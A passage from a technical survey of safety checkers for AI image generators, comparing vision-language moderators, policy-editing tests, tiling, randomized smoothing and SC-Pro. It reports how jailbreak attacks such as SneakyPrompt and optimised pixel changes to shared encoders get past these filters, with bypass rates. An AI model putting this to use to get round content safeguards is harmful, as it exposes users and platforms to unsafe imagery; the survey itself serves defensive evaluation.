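The developers got their labels in different ways. Helff and colleagues started from a public collection of morally charged photographs, added images from web searches and had people rate all of them. They then gave a model the correct rating and category for each image and had it write a rationale to match. Google labeled everything with its Gemini model, which let it train on far more images, about 10,000 generated ones for each policy and 120,000 from the web. Xu and colleagues collected roughly 525,000 training images from a web dataset and kept only those that four vision-language models all assigned to the same category. About 62% of their images are sexual and only 250 show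 self-harm.

Google also generated images near the boundary of each policy, using prompts that an older Google moderation model had misjudged. Adding these images raised F1 from 91.3 to 93.7 on dangerous content and from 82.3 to 85.0 on violence. *ShieldGemma 2* calls this data adversarial, but the images are hard to classify because of their subject, not because their pixels were altered.

Varying the question helps too. In an experiment with 2,000 training images, Xu and colleagues reached 62.7% accuracy when they asked only for a verdict under the full policy. Accuracy was 80.4% when they asked six different questions about each image, including one where the policy left out the relevant category and the model had to decline to name a category.

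### The main systems and their results

The table compares five moderators. Its last column draws partly on a comparison by Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*.

| Moderator | Developer | Parameters | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Technical University of Darmstadt and partners | 0.5 or 7 billion | Rules within nine categories, or switch a category off |
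| ShieldGemma 2 | Google | 4 billion | Policy text and threshold |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Meta | 11 billion | Switch categories off; new ones need retraining |
| SafeVision | University of Chicago, Virtue AI and partners | 2 or 8 billion | Policy text, including new categories |
| omni-moderation | OpenAI | Not public | Only the cut-off applied to its scores |

LlavaGuard, ShieldGemma 2 and SafeVision each scored highest on their own developers' tests. Helff and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a moderator's accuracy on safe and on unsafe images, and found 90.8% for LlavaGuard, 72.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 66.9% for omni-moderation and 50.3% for Llama Guard 3 Vision. On Google's test, ShieldGemma 2 had an F1 of 85.0 for violence and LlavaGuard 57.0, even though LlavaGuard was given Google's policy in its prompt. On one of SafeVision's two tests, SafeVision reached 92.0%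 accuracy, GPT-4o 83.4% and a larger LlavaGuard 72.7%.

These tests favour the developers' own moderator because it learned their idea of what is unsafe. SafeVision had a further advantage because it is built on one of the four models that selected the images. On UnsafeBench, which neither team made, its lead over GPT-4o shrank to 1.1 points (71.4% against 70.3%). SafeVision also wrongly flagged 16.3% of the safe images there, compared with 6.9% for GPT-4o.

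Omni-moderation and Llama Guard 3 Vision score low partly because the tests don't match what they were designed to do. OpenAI's omni-moderation, which the company describes as built on GPT-4o, checks images only for sexual content, violence and self-harm, while LlavaGuard's test also includes categories such as hate and animal cruelty. Meta designed Llama Guard 3 Vision to screen conversations with an AI assistant. It caught 0.56% of the unsafe images in LlavaGuard's test, and Na reports an F1 of 0.48 out of 100 on another set of harmful images, so it is a poor choice for checking images outside a conversation.

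Newer moderators focus more on following the operator's policy. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a compact model that judges images, documents and screenshots, accepts custom policies, and writes out its reasoning only on request. Its developers propose using it as a first line of defence and reserving the reasoning for audits. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that usually answer in five tokens or fewer. They also tested general models given the policy as a prompt.

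### Context and writing inside images

A moderator can consider an object's context. Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet, which has whole classes for rifles and tanks. It assigned 36,000 images to its category for weapons and drugs but judged only 11,000 of them unsafe. Across all categories, it flagged about 20,000 images, while Q16, another checker, had flagged more than 40,000. After inspecting images by hand, the team attributed the difference to Q16's failure to separate harmless pictures of weapons from illegal ones. They did not count either checker's errors on ImageNet. In a separate check on several datasets, people agreed with 88% of LlavaGuard's ratings.

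The language model also lets a moderator read a caption or slogan in the picture, but not all developers have trained theirs to do so. Google's scope for ShieldGemma 2, for example, excludes harm that comes from combining a harmless picture with overlaid words. Song and colleagues found that many models were better at judging nudity and violence than private information and text in images, and they attribute this to the finer detail that a model has to pick out in the latter two.

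Moderators also miss symbols that people recognise. GPT-4V missed the same tattooed swastika as Q16, and it also passed a well-known antisemitic caricature. Alecci and colleagues cite studies in which text that people could still read got past deployed moderation systems. An operator whose policy forbids hateful slogans or symbols should therefore include them in the baseline set as they would appear in pictures, with examples that are small, stylised or in different languages.

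### Changing the policy without retraining

The main appeal of these models is that their policy can be edited, so that ability needs its own test. Song and colleagues collected 265 images and paired each with several policies, almost always including some that allow the image and some that forbid it. For example, a policy for medical education may permit nudity that a family platform blocks. Three vision-language models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows exposed body parts or a medical setting, and fixed rules turned those facts into the correct verdict for each policy. People who judged the images without seeing these verdicts agreed with them 88% to 90% of the time.

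The policy shift score uses pairs with the same image but different correct verdicts. A moderator gets credit for a pair only if both its answers are right.

| Moderator | Accuracy | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7 billion parameters | 78.1 | 72.1 |

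A moderator whose verdicts didn't depend on the policy would be right about half the time, since about half of the correct verdicts are "unsafe", but its policy shift score would be close to zero. Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 2 come close to that pattern, so editing their prompts would have changed few verdicts on these images. However, Google trained ShieldGemma 2 on only three policies, and many of the policies in this test cover other subjects, such as brands and private data.

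PolicyShiftGuard learned from pairs like those in the test, though with different images. Let $s^+$ be the model's score for "unsafe" under a policy that blocks an image, and $s^-$ its score for the same image under a policy that allows it. Training adds the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\; d-(s^+-s^-)\big)$$

which disappears once the blocking policy produces a score at least $d$ higher. Since the image does not change, the model can reduce the penalty only by using the policy. Without this term, the average F1 of the larger model fell from 76.9 to 59.2.

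Some of the trained model's gain is specific to the policies it learned. Its accuracy was 86.3% on the types of policy used in training but 69.9% on new types, where Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% without special training. An operator with an unusual policy may do better with a strong general model.

Fine-tuning a model on one fixed policy can leave it unable to follow others. Piao and colleagues tested this with five policies that ranged from allowing everything to forbidding a kiss. After ordinary fine-tuning on the policy that allowed everything, their model labeled every image safe and scored zero on the other four. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts instead of making the model imitate sample answers, did less damage. But the best model they trained this way averaged 49.4 across the five policies, compared with 48.7 for the general model they started from. The test has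 only 62 pairs of images, so that difference means little.

Published scores for flexibility can also mislead. Helff and colleagues created exceptions by taking unsafe images and permitting the category each one violates, so the correct answer to every exception is "safe". Their combined score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on these exceptions and balanced accuracy. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 66.9, above omni-moderation's 60.2, even though it called nearly everything safe. A model that gets every exception right and has a balanced accuracy of 50.3%, about chance, would get the same 66.9. A useful test also needs policy edits that forbid something the old policy allowed.

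### Sensitivity to wording

The prompt affects accuracy even when the policy stays the same. Qu and colleagues tested GPT-4V on UnsafeBench with three prompts. It scored an F1 of 0.61 when simply asked to classify the image as safe or unsafe, 0.68 when the prompt also defined the forbidden content, and 0.71 when it was also told to forget its own definition of unsafe images. The definitions gave the model information it lacked, but the final three-point gain came from phrasing alone and is larger than the gap between many competing moderators.

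The team's majority vote over all three prompts scored 0.709, no better than the best prompt alone, and required three answers for every image. Voting makes sense for an operator who doesn't know which prompt is best, but a single test on a labelled baseline set can identify it.

The order and identifiers of the policies can matter too. Song and colleagues trained one version of their model with both fixed and another with both shuffled. Shuffling raised the average F1 of the 7-billion-parameter model by 7.2 points, which suggests that the fixed version had partly learned positions and labels instead of the rules. But it also lowered the policy shift score on new policies by 9.7 points, so shuffling alone is not a reliable fix.

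Users of a hosted generator cannot edit the moderator's prompt, so this sensitivity mostly causes accidental failures. A small change made to fix one complaint may shift verdicts in other categories. To catch such shifts, an operator can keep every version of the prompt and rerun the whole baseline set before a new version goes live. The operator can also rerun the set when a provider updates the model behind a hosted moderator, since that may shift verdicts too.

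### Altered images and the image encoder

Xu and colleagues tested SafeVision on altered copies of their own test set. Accuracy was 92.0% on the original images, 91.6% with added noise, 90.6% under a red filter and 90.3% at 90% of the original resolution, where SafeVision made about 40 more errors among the 2,454 images than it did on the originals. These results are reassuring about everyday handling, but the test was mild. Random noise had almost no effect on even the small classifiers in UnsafeBench, and the test did not include a search for changes that would fool SafeVision. Nearly half of the test images show weapons or drugs and only 86 are sexual, so the overall figure could hide a large drop in accuracy on sexual content. The audit of OpenAI's service by Alecci and colleagues used harsher changes of colour and noise and found much larger effects in some categories.

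Optimised attacks also fool these models. Qu and colleagues found that vision-language models withstood attacks better on average than small classifiers, but not under every attack. On web images, InstructBLIP kept 16.3% of its correct verdicts under DeepFool, while LAION's detector kept 42.3%. Under PGD, InstructBLIP kept 47.2% and LAION's detector almost none.

A moderator that answers in free text is harder to attack because the attack has to aim for a particular written answer, and this difficulty can make the moderator look more robust than it is. A moderator like ShieldGemma 2 is easier to attack because it outputs a score, which an attacker with a copy of the model can lower directly. Anyone testing such a moderator should also attack its score directly.

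The image encoder is a likely weak point. Developers often freeze it while they train the rest of the model, and many models share a few public encoders. An attacker who knows the encoder could fool the moderator without knowing its policy, prompt or fine-tuned parameters, much as one change to an image can fool several classifiers built on CLIP. Adding more policy text would not stop this attack, though it may be harder than attacking a small classifier, because the language model gets more detail from the image patches than a single embedding provides.

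Na's experiments suggest that frozen encoders also limit ordinary accuracy. He compared a moderator that reasons before its verdict with ResponseGuard, a smaller one that returns a score immediately. They did about equally well on text, and most of the difference between them came from prompts with images. The reasoning moderator paid almost no attention to the image when it reached its verdict. Na suspects that the frozen encoders in both systems are responsible. Both models screen conversations with an assistant, not generated pictures, and Na did not test attacks on the encoder.

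One possible fix is to use an adversarially trained encoder such as R-CLIP, but it is worse at making fine distinctions, which would weaken one of the reasons for using a moderator.

### Replacing the small classifiers or keeping them

The best argument for replacing small classifiers with a vision-language model is that it can recognize more kinds of harmful content. Xu and colleagues tested eight small classifiers and one commercial service on six datasets, each about a single subject, such as weapons, cigarettes or nudity. Most of them scored zero on at least one dataset because it lay outside what they had learned. Q16 was right on 76.5% of the self-harm set but only 6.5% of the sexual one. SafeVision, a vision-language model, scored between 74.0% and 97.0% on all six. It took 0.065 seconds per image when it returned only a label, about as long as the small classifiers. One model with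 one written policy is also easier to maintain than several detectors with separate categories and thresholds.

On sexual content, which most small classifiers were built for, the argument is weaker. Piao and colleagues list these F1 scores on the sexual images in UnsafeBench:

| Checker | F1, sexual content |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's built-in filter | 78.5 |
| LAION's detector | 73.8 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 72.9 |
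| QwenGuard, a sibling of LlavaGuard | 51.2 |
| Llama Guard | 44.6 |
| SafeGuard-VL, their own model | 89.0 |

The comparison is approximate because the small classifiers' scores come from Qu and colleagues and the moderators learned different policies. Still, an operator who replaced the Stable Diffusion filter with QwenGuard could catch fewer sexual images.

Keeping both also means that an attacker has to fool two systems. Alecci and colleagues conclude that moderation services built on large models should be one layer among several. The problem of shared encoders applies here too, since some vision-language models, such as LLaVA, use CLIP, as LAION's detector does.

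Whether a moderator belongs in an OR-rule depends on its false-alarm rate in each category. On the UnsafeBench images that Google relabelled, ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged 4.1% of the permitted images in the violence category, while GPT-4o mini, a small general model, wrongly flagged 37.5%. An operator could let the moderator block images only in the categories where it does well on the baseline set, and leave sexual content to whichever checker or pair of checkers catches the most at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

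## Scanning crops, scales and altered copies of the same image

A checker that does well on the baseline set can still miss an unsafe detail in the corner of a large picture. Rando and colleagues suggest checking an image's components separately. An operator can do this without retraining the checker, by running it several times on different versions of the picture.

### What a single pass loses

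CLIP's image encoder accepts only a small square. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard preparation, which shrinks the picture until its shorter side is 224 pixels and then keeps the central 224 by 224. A square picture 1,024 pixels wide keeps about 5% of its pixels, and a detail 128 pixels wide shrinks to 28. If the picture is 1,536 pixels wide and 1,024 high, the crop also removes a sixth of its width from each side, so the checker never receives those strips.

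An object's position affects a model's accuracy even when the crop keeps the whole scene. Chew and colleagues showed 17 models of the CLIP family photographs of two objects and had them choose the right description from four. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, a common version of CLIP, was right 94.2% of the time when the main object was near the centre and 76.7% when it was off to the side or underneath, and this 17.5-point gap was the smallest among the 17 models. The embeddings of individual patches still carried information about the off-centre objects, but the step that pools them into one embedding gave most of its weight to the middle. Drawing red boxes around objects helped some models a lot but did not improve ViT-L/14's off-centre accuracy.

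Crowded scenes cause a related problem. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the embedding of a picture with several objects has to be close to the sum of their separate embeddings, rescaled to length one. If $k$ equally prominent objects have unrelated embeddings, the picture's similarity to each is only

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Suppose a nude figure on its own scores 0.25 for "nude", well above the Stable Diffusion filter's threshold of 0.19. Adding one unrelated object that scores zero for "nude" lowers the score to 0.18, so the picture passes. Real embeddings don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but Kang and colleagues found that images with more than six to eight objects matched each object's label about as weakly as random noise did.

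A classifier trained on image embeddings may work better than matching them against stored phrases. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), simple classifiers of this kind identified objects' attributes with about 90% accuracy in scenes of two objects and about 60% in crowded ones. The scenes contained plain rendered shapes, so these figures are only a rough guide to accuracy in moderation.

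### The grid experiment in UnsafeBench

Shrinking is also a problem for grids of small pictures. When Qu and colleagues rebuilt 17 unsafe photographs as grids of 4, 9 and 16 panels, accuracy generally fell as the number of panels rose. When a checker shrinks a picture to 224 pixels wide, each panel of a 16-panel grid is only 56 pixels wide.

The evidence is thin because each checker judged only the sexual or only the violent photographs, so few that a single photograph changed its score by more than six percentage points. The researchers also chose photographs that the checkers classified correctly, so accuracy could only fall from the original. The decline from 4 to 16 panels is therefore more informative than the decline from the original to the first grid. Qu and colleagues did not test whether checking the panels separately restores the lost accuracy. It probably would restore much of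 it where a crop matches a panel, since the checker then receives an ordinary picture at lower resolution.

### Choosing tiles

The usual remedy is to check the whole picture and also a set of overlapping square crops, called tiles, each enlarged or shrunk to the encoder's input size. The operator first decides how small an unsafe detail can be and still matter. Call its width $r$. Let $T$ be the width of a tile, $s$ the spacing between neighbouring tiles, and $m$ the smallest width at which the checker still recognises such a detail after resizing. The tiles have to satisfy two conditions:

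$$s \le T - r, \qquad \frac{224\,r}{T} \ge m$$

The first condition makes neighbouring tiles overlap by at least $r$, so every such detail lies whole inside some tile. The second keeps the detail large enough for the checker to recognise. The operator can measure $m$ by shrinking unsafe images from the baseline set until the checker starts to miss them. If $r$ is 64 pixels and $m$ is 56, tiles can be at most 256 pixels wide and must start at most 192 pixels apart. The table shows a three-scale scan of a 1,024-pixel square image that meets these conditions at the smallest scale.

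| Tile width | Spacing | Number of tiles | Largest detail sure to fit whole in a tile | Width of a 64-pixel detail after resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (whole picture) | – | 1 | Any | 14 |
| 512 | 256 | 9 | 256 | 28 |
| 256 | 192 | 25 | 64 | 56 |

Scanning only the smallest tiles is not enough. CLIP was trained on images at one fixed scale, and *QLIP* (2025) argues that this biases the encoder toward medium-sized features. A face that fills a large tile may become an unrecognisable patch of skin in a small one. In *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 20 sexual or violent images, all of which OpenAI's moderation service flagged when whole. When they cut each image into 64 patches, the service flagged only 9% of the patches. That averages nearly six flagged patches per image, so blocking any image with a flagged patch might have caught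 many of the images, but the result shows how little of an unsafe scene is recognisable in small pieces.

Vision-language moderators also tend to guess at what lies outside a crop. To address this, *VModA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automatically finds objects, marks each one in the full picture and places an enlarged copy beside it. The model then judges the enlarged part with the rest of the scene in view. The system blocks an image if it finds a violation in any of the whole picture, the enlarged regions or written descriptions of the scene.

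Bao and colleagues tested VModA, which enlarges regions of an image as one of its steps, on 300 video frames of school bullying. Many came from surveillance cameras that didn't have the people involved in the centre of the frame. The best commercial service flagged 40.7% of the frames, and VModA flagged between 73.3% and 95.0%, depending on its underlying model. All 300 frames were violations, so this test could not measure false alarms. In another test, on protest photographs rated as having no violence, the commercial services flagged at most 3.8% and VModA flagged 8.0% to 30.4%. Some of these photographs contained aggressive text or racist symbols that the ratings ignored, so not all of the extra flags were mistakes. Both tests measured the whole system, so they don't show how much enlarging regions contributed.

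### The cost of many tiles

The scan in the table takes 35 passes through the checker. SafeVision labels an image in 0.065 seconds, so 35 passes would take about 2.3 seconds in sequence, or less if a graphics processor handles several tiles at once. Large models cost far more. At the rate that Qu and colleagues paid for GPT-4V in 2024, checking only the whole picture and the nine larger tiles would cost about 20 cents. VModA samples ten answers for each view, so a picture with five marked regions takes 60 model calls before a language model combines the answers.

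Choosing which pictures to tile by content or size makes more sense than tiling only those with a borderline whole-image score. The borderline rule would save computation, but it would miss the pictures that most need the scan, because a small unsafe detail may barely raise that score. A content rule could tile every picture in which a lightweight detector finds people, and a size rule could skip small pictures, which lose less detail when the checker shrinks them.

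False alarms add up as well. The simplest rule takes the highest score of any tile, which works as an OR-rule. If each of nine tiles wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures and the errors are independent, the rule blocks

$$1 - 0.99^9 \approx 8.6\%$$

of them, and with all 35 passes it blocks about 30%. Errors on real tiles are not independent. Neighbouring tiles share up to half their pixels in the middle row of the table, and all of them share the picture's lighting and style. A beach scene that confuses the checker in one tile will probably confuse it in the next, so several false alarms fall on the same picture and the total is lower. If all nine tiles always failed together, the rule would block only 1%.

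A checker with a 1% false alarm rate on whole pictures may well have a higher one on tiles, because its training images were mostly complete scenes and a close-up of a shoulder or a cheek can resemble nudity when the clothes are out of frame. The operator has to measure false alarms per picture with the full scan running, then raise the tile threshold until the rate is acceptable. If a scan checks nine tiles and their errors are independent, each tile can have a false alarm rate of only about 0.11% for the scan to block no more than 1% of harmless pictures.

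The checker can also take a vote among tiles instead of using the maximum score. If two of the nine tiles must agree, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless image, only 0.3% of harmless images are flagged. But a small violation often appears in just one tile. With the nine 512-pixel tiles in the table, a 128-pixel detail at a random position fits entirely inside two or more tiles only about half the time, and a detail in the corner never does. A vote therefore needs more closely spaced tiles, which means more passes through the checker. The maximum suits small, dangerous details, such as an explicit body part, while a vote suits content that tends to fill a scene.

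Scanning an image in tiles helps a checker catch unsafe content that is small or part of a larger scene, but it doesn't protect against optimised pixel changes. An attacker with a copy of the encoder can optimise the image to lower the highest tile score, just as they could against a group of detectors that rejects an image when any one of them flags it.

### Averaging over altered copies

Another approach is to keep the whole picture and alter it slightly. The operator makes $n$ copies with alterations $T_1,\dots,T_n$, such as a small shift, some blur, recompression or a conversion to grey, runs the checker $h$ on each and averages the scores:

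$$\bar h(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h\big(T_i(x)\big)$$

Unlike augmentation, scanning altered copies of an image happens when the checker is in use and doesn't change its parameters. An attack that depends on exact pixel values may fail on most of the copies. A grey copy is the obvious choice for handling unusual colours, because it discards most of what recolouring changes.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, applied this idea to ordinary image classification. Their model receives several copies of a picture at once, at different resolutions (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels for a 32-pixel photograph) and with random noise, jitter and small shifts in contrast and colour. It also makes predictions at several internal layers, because the researchers found that an attack which fools the final layer often leaves earlier ones unaffected. A rule called CrossMax combines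 these predictions so that no single overconfident layer can decide the result. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all its scores, then subtracts each category's highest score across the layers, and takes the median or a near-top value for each category.

They reported that, without any adversarial training, the model reached a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, against attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. If those results had held up, the method would have offered high robustness for little computation, because the model needs only a single pass per picture.

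In an independent test, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues retrained the model from the released code and got 61.8% and 47.9% with the same standard attacks. They then lowered these figures step by step. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 test images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set of strong attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
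| Also averaged over the model's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps and other refinements | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The original tests had failed because of gradient masking. Attacks such as PGD follow the slope of the model's loss, and the random alterations and CrossMax made that slope too jagged to guide them, although small changes to a picture could still fool the model. A simple check would have revealed this. When the team altered the model so that every picture had a small change that fooled it, the original attack found that change only 60% of the time.

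*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* also corrects its first version, in which Fort found a bug that had allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. The model still has little robustness in the corrected results, so an operator should not count on multiple resolutions and random noise alone to stop someone who can optimise against the checker.

### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

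One method of averaging over noisy copies comes with a proof. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves the guarantee for any classifier $f$, whatever its architecture. The smoothed classifier returns the verdict that $f$ gives most often when random noise $z$ is added to the picture:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_y \; P\big[f(x+z) = y\big], \qquad z \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

If the winning verdict has probability $p_A$, above one half, then no change of total size below

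$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter it. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Total size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is about 0.58.

A certified radius of 0.58 covers very little. A 224-pixel picture has 150,528 colour values, so an attacker who spreads a total change of 0.58 evenly over them moves each value by about 0.4 of a step out of 255. Changing every value by 8 steps, the usual budget in robustness tests, gives a total change of about 12, or about twenty times the radius. The certificate also doesn't cover recolouring, repainting or a new prompt, all of which change the picture far more. Within the radius, it guarantees only that the verdict stays the same, so if the smoothed checker wrongly passes an unsafe picture, slightly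 altered copies will pass too.

The method also requires heavy computation, because the operator can only estimate $p_A$ by running the checker on many noisy copies. *RRISE* (2026) reports that the original method takes up to 100,000 copies per picture and more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 pictures, or about 108 GPU-seconds each. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which extends the method to vision-language models, including for content moderation, considers such numbers infeasible for large models. An operator who wants only the majority verdict can use far fewer copies, but then has no certificate.

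Adding smoothing to an existing checker also has drawbacks. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ shifts a typical colour value by about 64 steps, far more than the noise that did not affect the checkers in UnsafeBench. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), certified accuracy drops sharply unless the classifier was trained on noisy images, and that training lowers accuracy on clean ones.

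*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes replacing the guarantee for each picture with one that holds on average over many pictures, which takes less computation. That may be enough for measuring a checker's general reliability, but it is a weaker assurance against attackers, who choose which pictures to submit.

### Checking the neighbours of a request

The operator of an image generator, unlike a platform that screens uploads, can generate similar pictures and check those too. *SC-Pro* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a prompt tuned to get past a checker often stops working after a small disturbance. The user can't control the random noise from which generation starts, and slightly different inputs tend to produce pictures with the same subject.

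The method makes 16 versions of the request. In the main variant, it disturbs the prompt's embedding $p$:

$$p_i = p + \eta\sqrt{d}\,\frac{n_i}{\lVert n_i \rVert}$$

Here $n_i$ is a random direction, $d$ is the number of values in the embedding, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the disturbance, with 0.15 working best. The first version is unchanged, and the other 15 are all the same distance from it. The generator makes a picture from each version, and the existing checker classifies all 16. The system delivers the original picture only if the share classified as safe exceeds a threshold. Another variant disturbs the starting noise instead. It was usually somewhat less effective because the starting noise mainly affects layout and fine detail.

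The table shows the share of 200 prompts that Stable Diffusion's built-in filter let through, alone and with SC-Pro. The last column shows results for a faster version of SC-Pro that makes the neighbouring pictures with a one-step model, a small generator trained to imitate the large one in a single denoising step.

| Prompts | Filter alone | With SC-Pro | With SC-Pro, one-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
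| Ordinary captions | 98.67% | 88.67% | 90.83% |
| Automated attack, SneakyPrompt | 67.33% | 18.67% | 32.50% |
| Human-written prompts from I2P | 48.67% | 12.33% | 54.83% |
| Automated attack, MMA-Diffusion | 30.33% | 2.83% | 8.83% |

SC-Pro stopped most of the attacks, but it also raised the share of ordinary captions that were blocked from 1.3% to 11.3%. Park and colleagues allowed thresholds that blocked up to 15% of ordinary captions. As with an added detector, a fairer comparison would first adjust the filter's own threshold so that its false alarm rate matched SC-Pro's. The size of the increase is also uncertain because the paper describes the ordinary captions as having an "NSFW" score above 0.99, which is puzzling for a harmless set.

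The results with MultiHeaded as the checker are more convincing. SC-Pro cut SneakyPrompt's success rate from 63.00% to 38.67%, while the share of ordinary captions allowed fell only from 98.83% to 97.50%. On the larger generator SDXL, with the built-in filter, SneakyPrompt still got 45.50% of its prompts through, down from 69.00%. All these figures count allowed prompts, whether or not the resulting picture was unsafe.

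Generating 16 images for every request took 65.27 seconds, and the one-step model cut that to 2.48 seconds. It can stand in for Stable Diffusion because 72% of the prompts that got past the checker on Stable Diffusion also got past it on the one-step model. On the I2P prompts, though, the fast version let more through than the filter alone. The fast version checks images from the one-step model, but the user receives one from Stable Diffusion, so an operator should also run the ordinary checker on the delivered image.

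Park and colleagues also tried adding noise to the finished picture and checking the noisy copies, which requires no extra image generation. Against SneakyPrompt, this let 37.00% through, down from 67.33% but about twice the rate with regenerated neighbours. Disturbing the prompt can turn a borderline picture into one the checker recognises, whereas pixel noise leaves the scene unchanged.

For picture editing, where the user also supplies an image, the team disturbed the embedding of that image. In a test with 61 pictures, this cut the share of attacks that the built-in filter allowed from 79.24% to 8.20%. SC-Pro also reduced the share of harmless edits that the filter allowed, from 97.81% to 86.89%.

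An attacker who knows about SC-Pro can get past it much more often. When Park and colleagues tuned SneakyPrompt against the random disturbances, the share of prompts that got past SC-Pro rose from 18.33% to 59.80%. They call this attack time-consuming because finding 200 prompts took seven days on one graphics processor, but that is only about 50 minutes per prompt, and a user may need just one. Against the editing model, fewer attacks got through after tuning than before. The team had trouble getting the tuned attack to converge, though, so this result is weak evidence that SC-Pro would withstand a better one.

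## Checking the prompt and the half-finished image as well as the output

SC-Pro has to generate extra pictures to learn more about a request. An operator already has the prompt, any picture the user uploaded, and the half-finished image at every denoising step, all of which take less computation to examine.

### What the prompt and the image each miss

Whether a generated image is unsafe depends on the random starting noise as well as the prompt. In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2026) generated ten images for each prompt in several collections, changing only the noise. In the I2P collection, 82.8% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image, but only 32.3% of all the images were unsafe. A filter that blocked exactly the prompts that produced unsafe images would therefore block about 61 harmless images for every 39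 unsafe ones.

A prompt's wording can also be a poor guide to the image it produces. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) gives "zombie" as an example of a harmless word that generators associate with violent pictures. Forbidding naked running in the prompt may still produce nudity, because generators represent prohibition poorly.

The finished image shows what the generator drew but not what the user wanted it for. A picture of a politician in handcuffs could be a scene from a satire or a forged news photograph, and sometimes only the prompt makes clear which.

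*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) examines pairs of concepts that are harmless separately but harmful together. The researchers asked systems to generate both from one prompt, merge two harmless pictures, or add one concept to a picture of the other. A filter that judges each input separately would find nothing harmful in any of these cases. When merging pictures, OpenAI's GPT-image-2 scored 22.76% and Qwen-Image 24.72% on the study's prevention measure, which the team considers critically low.

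### Two filters in series

The usual pair of a prompt filter and an output checker is another OR-rule, so its false alarms accumulate. A harmful request succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{prompt passes}) \times P(\text{image is unsafe} \mid \text{prompt passes}) \times P(\text{checker allows it} \mid \text{both})$$

The middle factor depends on the generator. When an attacker disguises a request to get past the first filter, the generator may not recognize the request either and may produce a harmless image.

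In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues first measured prompt filters and image checkers separately, on material that people had labelled. They used 3,750 harmful prompts and 10,000 harmless ones from real users, and 5,439 unsafe and 6,000 harmless images from ten generators. The table shows some of the results, with a dash where they did not test the system.

| System | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Unsafe images caught | Harmless images blocked |
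|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 15.6% | 1.6% | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% | 86.4% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 43.8% | 0.1% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Azure's moderation services | 32.4% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| MultiHeaded | – | – | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| Q16 | – | – | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| LlavaGuard | – | – | 44.9% | 4.1% |

GPT-4o's results are the clearest evidence for checking the output. It blocked more than half of the harmless prompts but under 3% of the harmless images, which suggests that judging an image is much easier than predicting it from the prompt. Adding examples to its instructions reduced the share of harmless prompts it blocked to 28.7%, still ten times the rate for images.

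The 4.0% for omni-moderation is hard to reconcile with other tests of OpenAI's service, such as the audit in which it flagged 91.2% of pornographic images. The benchmark includes hateful and political images, which the service does not check for, but that probably does not explain the whole gap. An operator should test the service on its own categories before trusting either figure.

Jin and colleagues then combined two of these filters, GPT-4o-mini for prompts and MultiHeaded for images. They tested the pair on 400 harmful prompts, using five existing automated attacks and seven image generators. The bypass rate is the share of prompts that got past both filters. The last column counts only those where people confirmed that the delivered image was harmful. The ranges cover the seven generators.

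| Attack | Access to a model's internals | Bypass rate | Confirmed harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | No | 54.0% to 58.5% | 4.25% to 8.0% |
| PGJ | No | 49.75% to 52.25% | 1.25% to 5.5% |
| SneakyPrompt | No | 6.75% to 8.25% | 6.25% to 8.25% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Yes | 4.25% to 5.25% | 4.0% to 5.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Yes | 0.5% to 0.75% | 0% to 0.5% |

Judged by the images users would have received, SneakyPrompt is at least as dangerous as DACA or PGJ, although its bypass rate is much lower. Nine in ten of the DACA and PGJ prompts that got through produced a harmless picture. The white-box attacks did worst, partly because their prompts contain odd strings of characters that a language model easily spots.

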